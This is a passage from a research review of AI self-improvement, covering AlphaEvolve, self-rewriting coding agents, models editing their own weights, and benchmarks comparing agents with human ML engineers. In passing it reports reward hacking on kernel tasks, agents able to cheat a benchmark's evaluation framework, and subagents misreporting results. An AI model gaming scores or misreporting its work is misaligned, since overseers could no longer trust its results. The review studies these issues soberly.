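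AlphaEvolve kept the formula because it scored well in a simulation of the data centers, and Google adopted it after it also did well on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen. It is easy to see why the formula works once it is written down, but that understanding came afterwards and may not have been needed.

These results weaken the complexity brake for the parts of AI design that a program can score. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because each advance needs deeper theory, but these advances needed little theory. The version of the argument about self-understanding doesn't apply, since Gemini didn't need to understand how its own weights work. Progress could still slow for a different reason, because each further gain might take more trials than the last.

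The cases are evidence that a model good at writing code can improve how models are trained, whereas Deep Speech 2 could only transcribe speech. But Walsh was asking about improvements to the learning algorithm, and the faster kernel shortened Gemini's training without improving its learning algorithm. Only autoresearch changed what a network learns, and it did so for a small network.

### Goals that are expensive to score

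Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scorer. A kernel is close to an ideal case because engineers can quickly time it on a chip, and speed is exactly what they want to improve. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents could work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has an efficient substitute, and he expects every leading AI company to do this.

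The time each trial takes matters a great deal. Karpathy's 700 five-minute experiments add up to 58 hours of training. If each took a month, they would add up to 58 years. This is why companies try ideas on small models first. Karpathy's changes carried over from 12 layers to 24, but moving to the largest models is a much bigger step, and Karpathy himself says that the work is a lot more complex at that scale.

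A quick substitute score can also mislead the search, because an AI may raise the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues measured it on kernel tasks and found a rate of 39% even in a research agent that people had spent two years developing. For goals such as sound medical advice or good research judgement, any quick automatic score is a substitute, and probably a poor one.

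Writing a good evaluation function is a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only after seeing what AlphaEvolve did with their first attempt.

Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals, but doubts that this will slow progress much. It argues that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The argument is plausible for the fixing, but someone also has to decide what to scale up and which fixes are worth the computing time, and a poor choice limits all the work that follows.

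Novikov told VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that his team tries to identify the critical pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact. The Gemini kernel that people picked took about 5% of the training time, so that choice limited AlphaEvolve's possible savings to about 5%, however good its edits were.

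## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

AlphaEvolve improved other programs, but its own search procedure stayed the same. An agent that can write code can also edit its own scaffold, and the edited agent can then make the next change. Experiments with such agents come closest to testing the stronger version of Walsh's objection, that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself.

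### An improver that takes its own text as input

In an early experiment, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program that they called an improver. It takes some other program s and a function u that scores programs, asks a language model L for better versions of s, and returns the version with the highest score. Since the improver is a program too, it can work on its own text, provided someone can score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues scored an improver by the average score of the programs it produces on a set of practice tasks. If û is that score and I₀ is the handwritten improver, each round computes

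I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

In words, the current improver searches for a better improver, and whatever it finds takes its place.

The practice task was to work out a hidden rule about strings of bits from examples, some of them mislabeled. With GPT-4 as the model, average results on new examples rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five tasks not used in the process. The score rose from 21% to 75% on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

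With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-improvement made the results worse. This is some evidence that skill at improving programs rises with general capability, though it covers only three models. Zelikman and colleagues don't call their system full recursive self-improvement because the model never changed during a run. They also point out that an improver that does better on the practice tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself, which is Walsh's distinction.

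### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s Jürgen Schmidhuber described a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this about changes to a language model with tools. A new search tool might help the model or make it perform worse, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with tests.

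Their system (DGM) started from one simple coding agent. It had a frozen model, meaning one whose weights never change, plus a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. The DGM then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
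2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well on those.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the DGM discards it.

On SWE-bench, where agents make changes to existing Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that scored 50% on SWE-bench was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, but worse than the best commercial agents.

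The new features were sensible engineering rather than new ideas about intelligence. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file at a time and replace a single passage, to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one, and to take earlier attempts into account. These features also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% on SWE-bench with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one.

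The archive helped because progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that built only on its top scorer would have abandoned that line. When the researchers removed the archive, so that every agent built on the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder and the system did worse than it had with the archive.

In another control, which bears directly on Walsh's distinction, the original agent made every modification throughout the run, so the agents being tested could improve but the agent editing them could not. Scores rose early and then leveled off, while the full DGM kept improving. The rest of the process was the same, so the improved agents were probably also better at improving agents.

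Skill at the task carried over to self-improvement here, as even Walsh should expect when both consist of editing code. A tool that makes it easier to change one passage in a file helps with both. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent with a higher score on coding benchmarks is better at improving itself.

Even within coding, an agent's own score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that accounts for this by judging each agent on a measure of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still be a favored parent.

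### When the task isn't coding

Jenny Zhang, the first author of the DGM paper, also led a follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested how far the assumption holds. It gives the example of an agent that writes poetry. Getting better at poetry wouldn't necessarily make the agent better at editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the DGM could not improve the handwritten procedure, designed for coding, that used test results to decide what the agent should change next.

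The follow-up project tried two tasks outside coding. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot training, it writes a reward function, the rule that determines which movements count as success for a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced by getting the robot to walk forward, and in the final test they had to get its body as high off the ground as possible.

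The original DGM had a median score of 0 on both tasks. After people rewrote its fixed procedure for each task, it got 59% of the paper decisions right and scored 0.348 on the robotics task. So the DGM could improve agents outside coding, but only when people adapted the procedure that decided what to improve.

A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent (the improver) edits the program, including its own code. There is no protected procedure above the improver, so it can also change how it looks for improvements. The starting version was deliberately crude. The task agent made one call to the model, while the improver received the location of the code and of earlier test results, the number of attempts left, and permission to change anything.

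After 100 iterations, the hyperagents got 71% of the paper decisions right and scored 0.372 on the robots. Both scores were higher than the hand-customized DGM's, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The hyperagents' robots usually learned to jump, whereas the customized DGM often settled for reward functions that made them stand tall. The system seems to have done for itself roughly what people had done for the DGM.

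The control with a fixed improver did much worse, scoring 0 on paper review and 0.213 on the robots. The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the model knew nothing about papers. Flipping a coin would get about half the decisions right, so fixing the format could account for most of the rise from 0% to 71%. Still, the fixed improver usually failed to fix the format, while the improver that could edit itself fixed it and then made further improvements.

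### Measuring the ability to improve

A higher task score can come from a better task agent or from a better improver. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k. Take an improver M and a task agent A, and let M produce up to k new agents, starting from A and building on its own results. M is not allowed to change while this happens. If S is the score on test problems that none of the agents have seen, and A* is the new agent that did best on a separate set of validation problems, then

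imp@k = S(A*) − S(A).

This is very close to the test that Walsh's objection calls for.

The researchers tested hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The grader receives a problem, a proposed solution and reference material, and has to predict the grade that human experts gave. Each improver had 50 attempts. The researchers ran every combination of original and evolved parts five times, and the table shows the median gain in accuracy with its 95% interval.

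| Improver | Starting task agent | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.13) |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.56) |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.66) |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 (0.54 to 0.63) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. Skill at reviewing papers and training robots helped little with grading mathematics, but skill at improving agents did transfer. By contrast, the customized DGM's agents had a median gain of 0 when the researchers moved them to mathematics, although they too had become much better at reviewing papers.

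This is good evidence for part of Walsh's argument. Outside coding, doing a task and improving at it were separate skills, and one system acquired the first without the second. But it is evidence against his conclusion, because the hyperagents acquired both. These runs selected agents only for their task scores and didn't measure how well they made improvements, so the better improvers presumably survived because their descendants did well.

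The evolved improvers had developed some useful ways of tracking their work. One wrote a program that recorded every agent's score and calculated whether the recent average was rising. Another kept notes between attempts. In a note from the paper-review run, it described one version as the most accurate but too harsh and a later one as better balanced, and proposed combining them next. This is a modest form of research judgement that seems useful in almost any field.

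The transfer result has two limits. The original grader scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so the 0.62 includes the gain from noticing and fixing this. The advantage also seems to be mostly a head start. In a longer, 200-iteration experiment where the improvers could keep changing themselves, the evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and the original ones 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the improvements were compounding, we would expect the gap to widen with time.

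The model was frozen in all of these experiments, and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents were fixed in the main ones. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues applied the idea to AI research. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that trains models, solves optimization puzzles, and improves other agents' prompts and code. These tasks are much closer to AI design than the bug fixes and feature requests in a coding benchmark. Each version of the agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, so it can't raise its score by spending more. AIDE² accepts a new version only if it gets the best score so far on data the agent couldn't see while working.

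In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a commercial agent that people at the company had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted only two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the commercial one. One of these benchmarks involved making a physics-based weather model's forecasts more accurate, a task unlike any used for selection.

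Much of the improvement probably came from using the budget better. The starting agent put its entire history into most prompts, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used short summaries, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller on the outside benchmarks and left money for more attempts. It also pursued several different approaches instead of always refining the best one. One accepted rewrite included a rule against choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule, they found it had never changed a choice.

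The paper's title calls this recursive self-improvement, but the recursion in the main run was only partial. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next edit, while the commercial agent did all the editing, so the improved agent never used its new skills on itself.

The researchers tested that separately in what they call the ignition test. The best agent from the first 50 steps did the editing in three new runs of 50 steps each. In three other runs, the commercial agent did the editing, starting from the same code. The average final score was 0.780 in the improved agent's runs and 0.782 in the commercial agent's. The improved agent's runs got close to their final score after about 20 steps and the commercial agent's after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the results inconclusive because three runs each are too few.

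The test also left out the crude agent that the process had started from. The improved agent did about as well at editing as a product of two years of human work, but without knowing how well the crude agent would have done, we can't tell how much its skill at editing had grown.

### Models that edit their own weights

All the systems described so far kept the same model and changed the program around it. By late 2026, researchers had also begun letting models edit their own weights directly, without training.

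Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, tried this with a very small model (0.8 billion parameters). The model reads a list of its weight matrices and statistics about them, proposes a change, and answers math questions with the changed weights. If it gets more of them right, the change stays, and the changed model proposes the next one. In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on grade-school math problems and from 7.0% to 32.2% on a harder set. One successful model differed from the original in only 16 numbers.

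This result is less impressive than it sounds because the original model had an unusually simple problem. It got stuck repeating itself and never finished about 90% of its answers, so almost anything that broke the repetition helped. The model also showed little understanding of its edits. When the list of matrices was in order, it mostly edited the ones at the top. Its full explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," which it had copied from an answer to a math question.

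Ling and colleagues ran the same kind of control as the DGM researchers, in which the original model did all the editing and only the copy that solved problems changed. Unlike in the DGM experiment, this made no clear difference. The model had become much better at math without becoming any better at editing itself, as Walsh would predict. That isn't surprising, since no longer getting stuck in a loop doesn't teach a model which weights to change. Random edits did as well as the model's on the easier problems but worse on the harder ones. Most runs also stalled. Across 12 runs that continued for eight more rounds on the harder problems, the accepted edits did not change accuracy on average.

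Larger models seem to edit themselves with more understanding. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave four sizes of one model family the same tools and instructions. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models mostly added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion model broke itself and withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the 27-billion model compared its internal states on finished and unfinished answers and used the difference to choose an edit.

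In a later series of eight sessions, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in the other three. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly by reducing the number of answers that ran out of space. Every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one.

The same model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote part of one of the copy's matrices with noise and told the model only that some values were corrupted. The model found the matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values. The copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping that matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55%, but the model also changed 19 undamaged matrices.

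These results count against the self-understanding version of the complexity brake, because the largest model had the most complicated workings and was the only one to improve them. However, the smaller models each had just one session on their own weights, the 27-billion-parameter model is also much better at programming, and finding a huge outlier is much easier than working out how a model reasons.

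Only one weight-editing experiment with a larger model has gone through several real generations. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had another 27-billion-parameter model write edits to its own weights, and each edited model then wrote the next edits. Over five generations, accuracy on the problems used for selection rose by 1.2 percentage points, then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, and finally not at all. On separate test problems, the total gain was 1.45 points. Zhang and Li conclude that the editor improves along with the model. They may be right, but they didn't test whether the edited models were better editors than the original.

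### The cost of checking a change

All of these systems need far more resources to test a change than to propose one. For AIDE², testing a new agent costs more than writing it, so the agents under test run on a cheaper model than the one that edits them. A single run of the DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks. In each generation, Zhang and Li's system tests eight candidate edits on 500 problems with four answers each, which means generating 16,000 long answers to choose at most one edit.

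Smaller gains take far more testing to detect. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks, and each attempts n different ones. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). For a true difference of d to be two standard errors wide, the number of tasks must be

n = 2/d².

Detecting a gain of 10 percentage points therefore takes about 200 tasks per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 20,000. Testing both agents on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but detecting half the gain still takes roughly four times as many tasks.

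Systems that test less than this will accept changes that scored well only by chance. In one set-up, Ling and colleagues kept any edit that produced even one more correct answer on 64 practice questions. In more than 40% of the rounds where they kept an edit, the model got worse on other questions. Zhang and Li's third generation, the best of up to eight candidates, gained 0.1 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. The DGM's Polyglot agent gained 24 points on the tasks used to select it but only 16.5 on the full benchmark.

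A change that scores well by luck does more damage in a loop than in ordinary research, because the next round builds on it. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one false acceptance can derail everything after it. Noise also kept them from settling the ignition test, since enough extra runs would have been too expensive.

This could slow any researcher, however intelligent. A more capable agent might propose better changes, but intelligence alone doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to tell a 1-point gain from luck. The agent could skip some of the testing if it understood why a change works and could predict the effect. Current systems give little insight into this. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of their best agent make it better and which are leftovers from earlier rounds.

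## Timed contests between AI agents and machine-learning engineers

Self-improving agents mostly compete with earlier versions of themselves, so their scores don't show how they compare with professional AI engineers. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, gives AI agents and human experts the same research problems and scores both in the same way. Testing Walsh's objection would also require comparing models with professionals in other fields, which RE-Bench doesn't do.

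### RE-Bench

Each of RE-Bench's seven tasks takes a person several hours of engineering. In one, Optimize LLM Foundry, the contestant must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. Others involve fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions, writing a scaffold that helps a model solve programming problems in Rust, and running an experiment on scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a network's performance changes with its size. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR designed the tasks so that most human experts make progress given a full eight hours. A score of 1 means that the contestant matched the performance of a human-written reference solution.

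METR found that agents beat the experts under short time limits but lost to them under long ones. The agents' advantage in short contests isn't surprising, since a language model can write a working script while a person is still reading the instructions. Their losses in longer contests have a lot to do with how they use the extra time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a common way to use 32 hours, in which the agent makes 16 separate two-hour attempts and, on most tasks, only the best one counts.

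If a single attempt has a probability p of reaching some standard, the probability that at least one of k attempts reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, while an agent that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has only a 1.6% chance. So repetition helps a lot with problems the agent can almost solve already, and hardly at all with harder ones.

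An expert who spends eight hours on one problem learns from her failed attempts and improves as she works, while the agent's sixteenth attempt is no better informed than its first. This is a small example of Walsh's distinction between doing a task and getting better at it, and in 2024 people were clearly better at the second. The difference matters in practice because tuning a single kernel at Google used to take months, and an agent that stops making progress after a few hours can't replace the person who does that work.

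The crossover doesn't show that models can't learn from their mistakes, because the evaluators chose to restart the agents. An agent that kept notes between attempts, as some of the hyperagents did, might have narrowed the gap without a better model. Getting better at one problem is also different from redesigning the learner.

These results are now almost two years old. In November 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with the 32-hour budget on five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that need internet access. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), which seems to contain the latest published result, gives Gemini 3 Pro an average of 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a mode that lets it reason for longer, an average of 1.27. On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution takes 94.

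Agents have therefore passed the reference solutions on the long time budget, where experts used to do better. This doesn't necessarily mean agents now beat the experts, because a score of 1 represents one person's solution, and the best of several experts' attempts could also score above 1.

### From Kaggle competitions to whole training systems

Other benchmarks cover different parts of the work. In MLAgentBench (2023), agents try to improve existing machine learning code. In MLE-bench (2024), they enter past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models, and win a medal if their entry would have earned one. In PaperBench (2025), they try to reproduce the results of published research papers.

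Scores on MLE-bench are hard to interpret because successful Kaggle contestants often publish their methods, and a model may have read the solution during training. On MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a medal rate of 71% for its best system and slightly more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers will soon need harder tasks to tell the best agents apart. Without them, research skill could appear to fall behind general capability, because a better model can't score much higher on a nearly completed benchmark.

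*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most demanding of the new benchmarks. It gave 11 agents six jobs that together cover most of the process of building an AI agent. The agents started from simple code, had no internet access, and had a limit of between four and 12 hours for each job. They competed against software that engineers at companies and universities had developed, running on the same chips. The best agent combined Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the company's coding scaffold, Claude Code.

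| Job | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Human-built system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | Error in predicting text, as perplexity (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 |
| Choose further training data for a small model | Accuracy after a fixed stage of reinforcement learning | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.82 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | Share of programming tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.99 |
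| Write software to run a large model | Simulated income in dollars per chip-hour | 11.52 | 8.18 | 1.41 |
| Write a coding scaffold | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models | Requests answered on time and completed | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 |

Opus 5.5's ratios average 1.25. GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 0.97, and the ten agents other than Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. More than half of Opus 5.5's lead over the human-built systems comes from the second row, without which its average would be 1.14.

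No people took part in this contest, though writing software in half a day that outperforms an established system is still impressive. The human-built systems were existing recipes that Zhou and colleagues ran under the same limits. They had to adapt the reinforcement-learning recipe from a machine with eight chips to one with four chips of a different kind, while the agents could spend their hours tailoring everything to the task. Engineers who knew these systems well might also have improved them a lot in 12 hours, which is why RE-Bench had experts attempt its tasks.

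The scores also depend on the scaffold the model runs in. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, scored 0.61 in Claude Code but 0.22 in OpenAI's Codex. A failed submission counts as zero, and six of the 11 agents failed to produce working software for running the large model. Zhou and colleagues also found that agents could cheat a standard evaluation framework on all six jobs, so they added safeguards that stopped every cheating method they had tried.

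### Do research scores rise with general capability?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a correlation between abilities, not the possession of many abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and language models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as for those of the same kind. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

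Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight. The benchmark closest to AI research was WeirdML, which involves writing code to solve unusual machine learning problems. Its weight was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions and 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems. By this measure, skill at machine learning is tied to general capability about as closely as other skills are.

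However, the models in these analyses come from different years, which by itself creates correlations between benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a separate capability scale and found that scores on it had a correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models. If scores on two benchmarks each followed release date that closely and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at about 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77, which is higher than Epoch's median. Epoch also notes that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

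Researchers also disagree about how many factors make up capability. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and one that found a single factor. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four, partly because some benchmarks that are trivial for people are hard for models, which makes it awkward to put both on one scale. *The Price of Intelligence* agrees with Epoch's index at 0.93 across 504 models, but concludes that its data leave open whether capability has one dimension or several.

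Epoch gives two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Good's argument depends on something like the deep world, in which skill at AI design improves along with the other abilities. In the contingent world, models get better at AI research because companies train them for it.

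Epoch cites the second-largest component in its data, which it calls "Claudiness", as mild evidence for the contingent world. Claude models did better at tasks that required many steps of action, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general capability would suggest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't bring exceptional mathematical ability.

*Frontis-MA1* provides more direct evidence. It trained an open model with 35 billion parameters on machine learning engineering, using tasks from a collection of 5,758 and excluding any that overlapped with the benchmarks. With the same scaffold, training raised the model's medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite from 39% to 61%. A better scaffold raised it to 71%, ahead of GPT-5.5 running in Codex and close to Kimi K3, a model 80 times its size. The model also improved on NatureBench Lite, where it matched the best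 known result on 70% of the tasks instead of 50%.

A small model trained in machine learning engineering presumably still doesn't match Kimi K3 at law or history. Its engineering skill rose far above its general capability because researchers trained that skill specifically. So a high score on research tasks is weak evidence for Good's assumption.

Few researchers have directly compared scores on research tasks with an index of general capability. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) does so for four models, using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Agents in the benchmark do interpretability research with sparse autoencoders.

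| Model | Intelligence Index | Research score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 |

Only the bottom two models change places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.80. The researchers conclude that skill at interpretability research broadly follows general capability. They may be right, but with only four models, a random ranking would have a correlation of at least 0.80 one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders). Two of the three component scores have a correlation of only 0.40.

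*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, rates agents on a capability scale modeled on Epoch's. Opus 5.5 ranks first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also took the first two places in *Singularity-Bench*, which didn't include Astra. So the research benchmarks are at least consistent in which models they rank highest.

Gemini 3 Pro is the best example of research engineering skill lagging behind general capability. Epoch notes that Google launched it with a table of 19 diverse benchmarks on which it was state of the art. But when Google DeepMind tested it on RE-Bench, it scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the average score by 0.23, so any lag in this family of models was short, though some of the gain may have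 come from longer reasoning.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out Walsh's gap. If models were always as good at AI research as they had been at everything else two years earlier, both scores would rise together, and only a comparison with professionals would reveal the delay. Where agents now match or beat human-built solutions to AI engineering problems, they show no sign of being behind at this kind of work and may well be ahead.

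### The trouble with tidy tasks

The strongest reason to doubt that we can learn much about AI design from these results is that nearly all the tasks are well specified. In its study of how long a task AI systems can complete, METR rated its tasks for messiness on a scale up to 16. Tasks from RE-Bench and HCAST, another METR collection, averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

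A task is messy if it depends on background that is hard to write down or if its outcome is hard to score. Every HCAST task, by contrast, comes with a short, unambiguous description and a scoring program. METR checked whether messier tasks changed its results and found little difference, but none of its tasks was as messy as writing a paper, so its results may not hold for work that messy. RE-Bench's designers have also supplied much of the research judgement by choosing the problem, the time limit and the score to improve.

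Google DeepMind treats a low RE-Bench score as a reason to think that a model won't speed up AI progress much. It doesn't treat a score above 1 as proof that a model will, because the tasks cover only a narrow subset of what AI researchers do. The company's critical level for automation is a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. An average score of 1.27 is still below the score at which the company would start to worry about a model reaching that level.

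Longer tasks with more freedom leave more room for research judgement. In the *Singularity-Bench* job of choosing training data, the agents didn't know which tests would decide their score, so they had to run their own experiments to find a good mixture. Every hour they spent on experiments left an hour less for the real training run. Five of the 11 agents did worse than an equal mixture of all the data sets, and four would have done better to skip the extra training. Opus 5.5, the strongest model, beat the human recipe by 82%, its largest margin on any of the six jobs. Because the choice of experiments mattered a great deal in this job, the result is some evidence that judgement improves with general capability too. But Zhou and colleagues had chosen the goal, the data and the deadline. A researcher at an AI company would also have to decide whether this stage of training deserved 12 hours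 on those chips, and that kind of decision only comes up when agents run a whole research project.

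## Research projects run by AI agents from start to finish

No program can automatically score a whole research project. The result is usually a paper, and somebody has to judge whether it answers a question worth asking. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced a way of doing this that they call a shadow evaluation:

1. Find researchers who have written a good AI paper but haven't made it public.
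2. Give an agent the paper's main question, without the paper or its findings.
3. Let the agent do its own research and write its own paper.
4. Ask the original researchers to grade that paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

The agent can't have seen the answer in its training data and can't find it on the web, and the judges have already spent months on the same question.

### The two questions

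Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI conferences.

The personas question came from a team that included AISI researchers. A language model has stable habits, such as being cheerful or cautious, which affect how it behaves after further training. The agent had to find out whether researchers can break these habits into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights.

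The tables question came from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto. It concerned networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data, for example in medicine or finance. Their predictions can get worse without anyone noticing when new data differ from the examples the networks were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes, such as a change of units, and to explain why its method worked especially well for this kind of network.

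The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had a Linux machine, web access, rented chips for experiments and $3,000 in model credits. After the five days they were given, both agents handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time, so the team gave them a sixth day. People also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked the agents to make the papers more readable, but gave no help with the research.

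### Good engineering, rejected papers

The agents did the engineering better than expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the papers hid or misrepresented results. Subagents, extra copies of the model that do part of the work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

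The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had chosen five traits by hand, including "formal" and "verbose", with no theory behind the choice. It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list. If you train a model on cheerful text and then count cheerful words, you may greatly overestimate your control over how cheerful it is. The agent also found that its method was no better than an existing one with the same training budget. Africa found one result interesting. Training a model on the *style* of misaligned answers didn't make it give harmful answers in general, although other narrow training on harmful answers can do that.

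Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected mainly to its logic. The agent had tried several warning signals from inside the network, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead proposed an alarm based on the network's confidence in its predictions, but earlier papers had described that idea. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

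### Early choices and unused advice

Both agents gave up on their more ambitious ideas early. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods, but chose one after five hours because a quick test looked good. The tables agent tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and didn't change direction in the more than 100 hours that remained.

Both agents rejected ideas on the basis of small experiments, mostly with artificial or hand-picked data. Small experiments often miss real effects. If one of the six approaches would have worked, and a small test had a 30% chance of showing it, the agent would have rejected that approach 70% of the time. The agents also started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so rejecting ideas too quickly pushed them toward weaker ones.

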